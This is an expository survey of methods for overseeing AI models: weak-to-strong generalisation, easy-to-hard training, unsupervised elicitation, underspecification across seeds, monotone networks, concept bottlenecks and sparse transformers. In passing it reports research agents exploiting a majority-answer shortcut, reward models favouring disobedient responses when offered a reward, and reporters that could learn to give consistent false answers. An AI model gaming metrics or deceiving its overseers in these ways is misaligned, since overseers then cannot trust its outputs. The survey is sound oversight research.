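The confidence reward raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student, but no method worked in every setting. The poor result on preferences matters most for oversight, because the students in that task were reward models. The effect of student size is also hard to extrapolate, since larger students recovered more of the gap on the language benchmarks but less of it in chess.

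Burns and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the intended task easy to find. A model that can write code has probably also learned to represent whether code does what a user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of the model's existing abilities to use, which they can do even if some of them are wrong.

Some of their experiments support this. The largest models did about as well on many tasks with five correctly labelled examples in a prompt as they did after fine-tuning. In another test, a linear probe trained on correct labels was right 72% of the time on the pretrained model and 78% after the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the network.

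The supervisor may also know things that the student does not. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%. It attributes the gain to the two models' complementary knowledge, which the supervisor's accuracy alone does not measure.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Training a student to match its supervisor's labels also rewards it for matching the supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student would copy every mistake and the PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues found that students did copy some mistakes. Agreement between student and supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right 75% of the time and a student agrees with it 85% of the time, they must give the same wrong answer at least 10% of the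 time.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language benchmarks, but finding that point required correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also argues, from theory, against long training on weak labels. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

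A geometrical example shows why a student copies some of its supervisor's mistakes but not others. Suppose the correct function is the point (0, 0), and the student can represent only points on the horizontal axis. The supervisor is at (3, 4), so its squared error is $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$. The student gets as close to the supervisor as it can, which is (3, 0), so it copies the horizontal error but not the vertical one. Its squared error is 9, and its squared distance from the supervisor, called the misfit, is 16. By Pythagoras' theorem, the student's squared error is the supervisor's squared error minus the misfit.

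*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a more general form of this relation,

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \leq \text{Error}_{\text{supervisor}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a remainder that can cancel the benefit. Disagreement with the supervisor is therefore a good sign only under certain conditions. Analyses of this kind often assume that the student can represent the correct function, as it could in the example.

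The student at (3, 0) has inherited the horizontal part of the supervisor's error and none of the vertical part. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) concludes that, for students of this type, only the part of the supervisor's error that the student's geometry transmits affects the result, so the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one. A supervisor at (0, 10) has a squared error of 100 but would produce a perfect student, while one at (2, 0) has a squared error of only 4 but would pass on all of it.

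This is a particular worry with human supervisors. Language models learn from human text, so they may represent human mistakes very well. Burns and colleagues point out that their results may be too optimistic because their students had no comparable training in imitating small models. The students may also have seen similar tasks in their pretraining text. As a partial check, the researchers had AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervise a newer model that had never seen classification labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet.

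Much of the later work on copying is theoretical. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage complex solutions) and stopping training early as the usual explanations for a student's success. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) argues that theories based on misfit, or on a student's inability to fit mistakes, typically don't guarantee that gradient descent will find the better solution. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers supervisors and data with systematic biases, the case closest to human error. It proposes retraining the student on the examples the student is most confident about, which could help only if the student's confidence is a better guide to the truth than the original labels are.

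In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues recently had nine AI agents search for better training methods on a dataset of chat preferences. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their best method also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. The team also tried one of the leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

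The agents received a PGR score each time they submitted predictions, which requires correct labels to calculate. An overseer could not search for a method this way if nobody could check the system's work. The agents also found shortcuts. On the mathematics problems, for instance, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct, so choosing it required neither the supervisor nor the student's abilities.

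### From easy questions to hard ones

Another approach, easy-to-hard generalisation, trains a model only on easy tasks, where people are sure their labels are correct, and then has it attempt hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) contrasts this with weak-to-strong generalisation, where the supervisor also labels hard tasks, but unreliably. Correct labels give the model no mistakes to copy, but they don't rule out the human simulator, which also answers every easy case correctly.

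*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) measured how well models trained on easy data perform on hard questions whose answers people know. Training on easy data closed 70% to 100% of the performance gap between a model without supervision and one trained on hard data. When hard labels were noisy or expensive, easy labels could give better results. But the benefit may shrink as the difference in difficulty between training and test data grows, and the models might have memorised some of the hard answers in pretraining.

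Difficulty is only one way in which new cases can differ from the training data. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, built 69 tests, each with one kind of data for training and another for testing. They trained reward models to judge which of two responses followed an instruction better. For each test, let $S$ be the accuracy after training on the original kind of data, $T$ the best accuracy after training on the new kind, and $Z$ the accuracy without any fine-tuning. Their two measures are

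$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{differential elicitation} = \frac{S-Z}{T}$$

If $S$ is 72%, $T$ is 90% and $Z$ is 63%, elicitation is 80%, but differential elicitation is only 10%, because the model could already do most of the task.

LLaMA-30B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, did not learn to judge whether a response followed the instruction, although it seemed to generalise very well. After it was trained on Python programming, its elicitation on questions about American history was 87%. But in other tests, it preferred disobedient responses when the prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying, and it favoured common human misconceptions.

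Clymer and colleagues compared the trained model's choices with a simple rule that picks whichever response the pretrained model assigns a higher probability. The trained model's choices matched the rule's on 70% of the new examples and were correct on only 66%. One explanation is that features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, are easier for the model to use than instruction-following. The researchers consider their evidence for this explanation weak.

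The GENIES benchmark contains 15 of the hardest tests. The best of seven methods looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated good responses from bad ones. Its differential elicitation averaged 12%, compared with 4% for standard fine-tuning and a rough ceiling of 48%. The method was close to or below chance on 6 of the 15 tests. Standard fine-tuning was more accurate when training and test data were of the same kind (94% compared with 86%), so a developer who looked only at that accuracy would have chosen the method that generalised less well.

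### When the truth is not the most prominent feature

Unsupervised elicitation uses no human labels. One such method searches for true and false labels that are logically consistent and that a language model can easily predict from each other. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task designed to make the method fail, in which the poem counted as better was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's representation of a good poem favours mentioning the sun.

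The opposite problem occurs when the model readily represents something other than the intended concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested easy-to-hard and unsupervised methods on such cases. In one test, the methods had to identify correct solutions to mathematics problems after the researchers added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation instead changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense by less than 2. Presumably, the models represented a person's opinion more strongly than punctuation.

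Another dataset contained political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method's answers still matched the statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues also tested the detection of malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. They measured how often a method ranked a safe example above a malicious one; random ranking would do so half the time. A probe trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger scored best, at 0.87, on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on a model with 8 billion. No other method exceeded 0.75. Combining easy labels with unsupervised training, or averaging several predictors, helped in some tests but not reliably.

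Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods. Some of those methods rely on similar rewards for confidence, and a student trained this way may be confident about the wrong feature.

### Checking the assumption about bias

The methods differ in what has to make the intended rule easier to learn:

| Method | Assumption about the bias | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising dishonest reporters | Translating what the model knows costs less than simulating a person | Hide known facts from the people who label scenes and see whether the reporter reveals them |
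| Weak-to-strong training | The task is easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes | Add typical human errors to the labels and count how many the student copies |
| Easy-to-hard training | The rule learned from easy cases still holds for hard ones | Test on hard cases that experts have labelled |
| Unsupervised elicitation | The truth is more prominent to the model than other features | Add a competing feature and see whether the answers follow it |

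Each check uses cases whose answers somebody knows. Applying its result to cases nobody can judge requires a further generalisation, so the checks can make an assumption more plausible but can't prove it. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method for detecting illegal behaviour that people would miss could fail unnoticed until the damage was done.

Burns and colleagues suggest some properties of the right generalisation that overseers could measure without knowing the correct answers. It should disagree with the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, require little change to the model, and give consistent answers to related questions. Failing such a test would be stronger evidence than passing it, because human beliefs may also be easy for a model to represent, and a reporter could learn to give consistent false answers.

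Developers can also run the tests on smaller models first, which can give some warning of where a larger one will generalise badly. Across the 69 tests by Clymer and colleagues, the accuracy of LLaMA-30B after standard fine-tuning correlated at 0.95 with that of a 13-billion-parameter model, 0.90 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.74 with a 3-billion-parameter model. However, the correlation weakened as the difference in size grew, and the largest difference was only about tenfold.

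## Do strong biases make a system easier to oversee?

A strong bias makes a system easier to oversee if it suits the task and people can work out what it implies. A bias can be strong without meeting either condition. Most of the methods in the previous section relied on whatever bias a pretrained model already had. Developers could instead build in a stronger bias, so that fewer rules fit the same labels. Several designs try to do this in a way that people can follow.

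### Narrow, suitable and legible

Suppose a program must decide whether to shut down a machine that has three warning lights. We write 1 for a light that is on and 0 for one that is off, so 100 means that only the first light is on. In its two training examples, the program should shut the machine down at 100 and keep it running at 011, so $f(100)=1$ and $f(011)=0$. The examples fix the output for two of the eight combinations of lights, so $2^6 = 64$ functions fit them.

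Now suppose the program can return only monotone functions, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output. An extra warning light then never cancels a shutdown. Adding lights to 100 gives 110, 101 and 111, so the function must shut the machine down for all three. Removing lights from 011 gives 010, 001 and 000, so it must keep the machine running for those. This settles all eight outputs and leaves only the function that shuts the machine down whenever the first light is on. An overseer can work this out without running the program.

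The program may still be wrong. Suppose the third light means that the machine is cooling a tank, which will overheat if the machine stops. Then the correct output for 101 is 0, but the program gives 1. It has only one candidate function, so it gives no indication of uncertainty. If someone adds the input 101 and its correct output to the training examples, no monotone function fits them all.

A bias can therefore narrow the options without leaving good ones. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), a review of several kinds of bias in AI, points out that at least one function that fits the training data gets every new input wrong. For the machine, this function reverses the correct answer on all six unseen combinations. A program that always returned it would have as narrow a bias as the monotone program, but would do worse than tossing a coin, which gets three of the six right on average.

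A system with a narrow bias can also be hard to predict. A program could store all 256 functions in a scrambled order and return the first one that fits the examples. Any set of examples would then leave exactly one result, but an overseer couldn't predict its output for the input 101 without searching the list. Fixing a neural network's random seed should, in principle, also leave only one possible result, but people can't predict the network's behaviour from the seed.

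A bias can be narrow, suitable or legible without being all three. For example, a linear reward over a short list of named features is narrow and legible, but it is unsuitable if people care about something missing from the list.

### Training runs that agree only in testing

When a bias is weak, arbitrary details of training can determine which function a system learns. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

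The researchers then tested pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". Neither sentence follows from the other, but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that one does. The copies' accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in images, medicine and language. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They distinguish this from cases where relying on the wrong feature helps on the training data, as with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. We would expect every retrained copy of that classifier to rely on the marks. If retrained copies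 behave differently, the training data did not determine which behaviour the model would learn.

Researchers trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times. On ordinary photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not clearly predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. In another experiment, two copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease gave almost equally reliable probabilities for images from the four kinds of camera in the training data, but their reliability differed markedly for images from a fifth kind.

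Later studies show that the copies often split into distinct groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, from hundreds of seeds. On 40-digit numbers, transformers of many sizes split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that some language models settled on a general rule, based on either sentence structure or word order, and behaved consistently on unfamiliar sentences. Others kept switching between rules during training, although their accuracy on familiar sentences stayed steady.

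Larger models can be more consistent even if nobody builds in a stronger assumption. Zhao, Qin and colleagues reset the upper layer of a language model with half a billion parameters 80 times and retrained it each time on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored close to 0% because they never learned the answer format, while others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. A model three times as large, trained on the same mixture, consistently scored about 25% or higher. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions of larger models became more alike again late in training, but those of smaller models never did.

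Safety training doesn't remove the variation either, at least in models with about a billion parameters. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how often each of 150 models failed to refuse each of a large set of harmful prompts. These rates correlated at 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, but only 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data. Repeating a run with the same seed hardly helped, because small differences in hardware and software still changed the result.

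Agreement on test data can also hide differences in how models reach their answers. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that two models may make the same predictions while relying on different evidence. The colour rule and the shape rule in the block learner's workshop are an example.

These results are good evidence that weakly constrained training is hard to predict, but weaker evidence about whether a stronger bias would help. McCoy and colleagues suggested stronger biases and more varied training data as remedies, but tested neither. The most direct evidence comes from *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, where tuning a transformer's design to a task largely removed the variation between seeds on some algorithmic tasks. Most of the tuned designs, however, suited only their own task. D'Amour and colleagues add that a better bias need not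 lower ordinary test accuracy. Among the fifty image classifiers, the copies that handled pixelated images best were about as accurate on ordinary photographs as the rest.

### Monotone networks

Engineers can make a network monotone in chosen inputs by forbidding negative weights and using activation functions that never decrease. Raising one of those inputs then cannot lower any neuron's output, so it cannot lower the network's final output.

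With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, this method produces only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. Such a network can represent a risk that grows faster and faster with temperature, but not one that rises and then levels off. Older designs avoided the problem with activation functions that level off at both ends, but these make training harder. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, instead alternate ReLU with a mirrored version that replaces positive numbers with zero. Combining the two gives, for example,

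$$f(x) = \max(0,\; 1 + \min(0,\; x-1))$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ does and then stays at 1. They prove that networks of this kind need only four layers to approximate any monotone function. A four-layer network with ordinary ReLU and no positive weights can do the same, because each layer reverses the direction of change and four reversals cancel out.

The architecture guarantees monotonicity for every input, however different it is from the training data. A simpler method penalises the network during training whenever its output falls as an input rises. Sartor and colleagues point out that developers usually apply this penalty only at the training examples, so monotonicity may not hold elsewhere.

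One can also check a network after training. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, increase the penalty until a mathematical optimisation program can prove that the network is monotone everywhere. This works with many architectures, but according to *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023), such proofs can take a prohibitive amount of computing.

Building in monotonicity used to reduce accuracy. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) used automated theorem provers to make ordinary networks monotone, and these networks outperformed two designs with built-in monotonicity on four real-world benchmarks. The design by Sartor and colleagues compares favourably with older monotone architectures and can in principle represent every monotone function. But if the true function isn't monotone, no monotone network can fit it.

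The guarantee lets an overseer cover many inputs with a few tests. Suppose a monotone network estimates the risk of an explosion as 0.3 at 40 degrees and 2 bar of pressure, and as 0.4 at 60 degrees and 3 bar. Its estimate for every combination in between must then lie between 0.3 and 0.4, whereas an ordinary network could give any value there.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, apply this idea to systems that change over time, such as road networks in which more cars now never lead to fewer cars later. To prove that a system is safe, they look for a function $B$ that is at most $\delta$ at every permitted starting state, above $\delta$ at every unsafe state, and satisfies

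$$B(x) \leq \delta \;\Rightarrow\; B(f(x,u)) \leq \delta$$

where $f(x,u)$ is the state that follows $x$ after a disturbance $u$. A system that starts with $B$ at or below $\delta$ can then never reach an unsafe state.

Checking this condition at every state would normally be impossible. But if $f$ and $B$ are both monotone, one can divide the states into boxes and check only the highest corner of each box under the largest disturbance, because every other state in the box leads to a value of $B$ that is no higher. Alavi and colleagues used such checks to certify simulated oscillator networks with up to 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Competing methods failed to finish or ran out of memory.

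The method assumes that the system is monotone and doesn't test it. People have to know that already, for instance from the physics of traffic, and the certificate means little if they are wrong. Many real systems aren't monotone, though mathematicians can embed them in larger ones that are. The method also requires the unsafe states to be the high ones, such as too many cars on a road. It is hard to apply to a chatbot, because sentences have no natural order from low to high.

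### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts from the input, then computes its output from those predictions alone (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025). A network that grades arthritis from X-rays might first estimate whether a knee has bone spurs and a narrowed joint, then calculate the grade from those estimates. A doctor who notices a wrong estimate can correct it and see how the grade changes.

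This property holds for every input, but a concept's value can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose the network gives bone spurs a probability of 0.91 when an X-ray comes from one hospital and 0.93 when it comes from another. A doctor would read both values as meaning that spurs are almost certainly present. The second stage can use the difference to identify the hospital, and so rely on the fact that one hospital treats more severe cases.

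Researchers call this leakage. It can raise accuracy, but *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that it undermines the meaning of the concepts. Leakage also means that correcting a concept can make the grade less accurate. For example, a doctor who changes the bone-spur value to 1 also removes the information about the hospital. The paper therefore treats a model's performance after such corrections as the only robust indicator of interpretability.

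A later design, the concept embedding model, gives each concept several numbers instead of one. These models often match the accuracy of unrestricted networks, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that they may leak even more. A hard bottleneck instead rounds each concept to 0 or 1. With five concepts, the second stage has only 32 possible inputs, so an overseer can list the grade it gives for each. Rounding reduces accuracy if the five concepts leave out something the task depends on.

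Even with a hard bottleneck, the first stage may not recognise bone spurs correctly. It is an ordinary network, and it might predict spurs whenever an X-ray shows the marks of a particular scanner. The network would then feed wrong concepts into the list of 32 grades, even though the list itself was still exactly right.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage is not always harmful, and that when the list of concepts is incomplete, it is unclear in what sense a leaky model is less interpretable. In its test of a model with 22 values for named concepts and 500 unlabelled values, traditional measures did not show the model to be less interpretable. A partial explanation can still be useful, as experts' own explanations are. This is a fair defence of using leaky models to explain decisions, but the defence helps less with predicting them, because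 an overseer who knows the 22 named values can't tell when the other 500 will change the answer.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Monotone networks and concept bottlenecks require people to know something about the task. Sparsity requires less, because it is meant to make whatever the network learns easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They started with a full network, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of it and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept.

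The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether the model closes a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention step copies the type to the point where the text ends.

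A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but only 0.02 among 100 tokens. The researchers predicted from this that a long nested list would make the model wrongly close only one bracket, and it did. The same kind of input also caused this error in ordinary transformers of similar ability. The researchers also correctly predicted that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make the sparse model close a simple list with two brackets.

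This is a stronger forecast than the score for image classifiers in the section on forecasting, which predicted only how often a network would be right. Here, people predicted a particular mistake and the inputs that would cause it. But they had to understand the trained network to do so. They could not have predicted that the model would count brackets by averaging just from knowing that its weights would be sparse.

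Sparsity guarantees that, on every input, a neuron directly affects only the few parts of the network it connects to. It also makes readable neurons more likely, but doesn't guarantee them. Only some neurons in the quotation-mark circuit had the same meaning throughout the training data. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights individually, far more than in ordinary transformers.

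Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. The researchers closely studied three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. More capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

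A sparse model could also be used to study a capable ordinary model, so that nobody has to give up the capable one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing transformer, with extra layers that translated between their internal activity. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary transformer, it became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect, and these results are preliminary.

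### When every run makes the same mistake

A system can behave consistently and still be wrong. The copies of BERT that varied so much on swapped subjects and objects hardly varied on passive sentences. Given "The senators were helped by the managers", almost every copy wrongly concluded that the senators had helped the managers, and accuracy on such sentences ranged only from 0% to 4%. On the ordinary test data, all 100 copies got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong, though some of those 526 were arguably mislabelled.

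The same problem can arise within a single model. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) had language models write several programs for descriptions that left part of the task open. For between 50.3% and 73.0% of these tasks in one standard collection, all ten programs behaved identically, so comparing them would not have revealed the ambiguity.

A strong bias can therefore remove a useful warning. Suppose ten programs each choose at random from the 64 functions that fit the two examples of the machine with warning lights. The chance that all ten agree about 101 is 1 in 512, so they would almost certainly disagree, which would alert an overseer. Ten monotone programs would agree every time, even when the machine was cooling the tank.

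This objection is strongest when overseers rely on disagreement to find mistakes. If they know the bias, they can look for its mistakes directly. Someone who knows that a program is monotone can ask whether any warning light should cancel a shutdown, without comparing ten programs. Overseers also need to find a shared mistake only once, whereas they have to test every new model for a mistake that appears in only some training runs. But until someone finds the shared mistake, every copy in use will fail on the same inputs.

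### Strong biases that people cannot read

Pretraining gives a model a strong bias that nobody chose in detail. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, models from one pretraining run failed to refuse nearly the same set of prompts, even after separate rounds of safety training. The pretrained weights largely determined which prompts these were, but overseers could identify them only by testing. Similarly, people could not have worked out the broad effects of fine-tuning on insecure code from either the code or the weights.

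People can also overlook the consequences of a bias they can state exactly. Gradient descent on a linear model favours small weights. For the cleaning robot, this bias and a change of units together produced a reward that depended almost entirely on what the camera could see. Someone who thought to check could have calculated this in advance.

An opaque bias still has some value for oversight if it stays the same across models, because tests of one model then provide evidence about the others. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that a developer can learn a good deal about a new version of a chatbot from an older version built on the same pretrained model, but much less from one pretrained separately. This evidence covers only the kinds of input tested, whereas a legible bias such as monotonicity also lets people draw conclusions about untested inputs.

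Developers of the most capable systems have reasons to avoid such constraints. Sparse models need far too much compute, monotonicity doesn't suit text, and if Sutton's bitter lesson holds, general methods will overtake designs that depend on human knowledge. Constraining only one part of a system is more practical. For example, an ordinary network could read a machine's warning lights from a camera image, and a monotone rule could decide whether to shut the machine down. The rule would guarantee that an extra light never cancels a shutdown. But if the network misread 101 as 001, the rule would keep the machine running.
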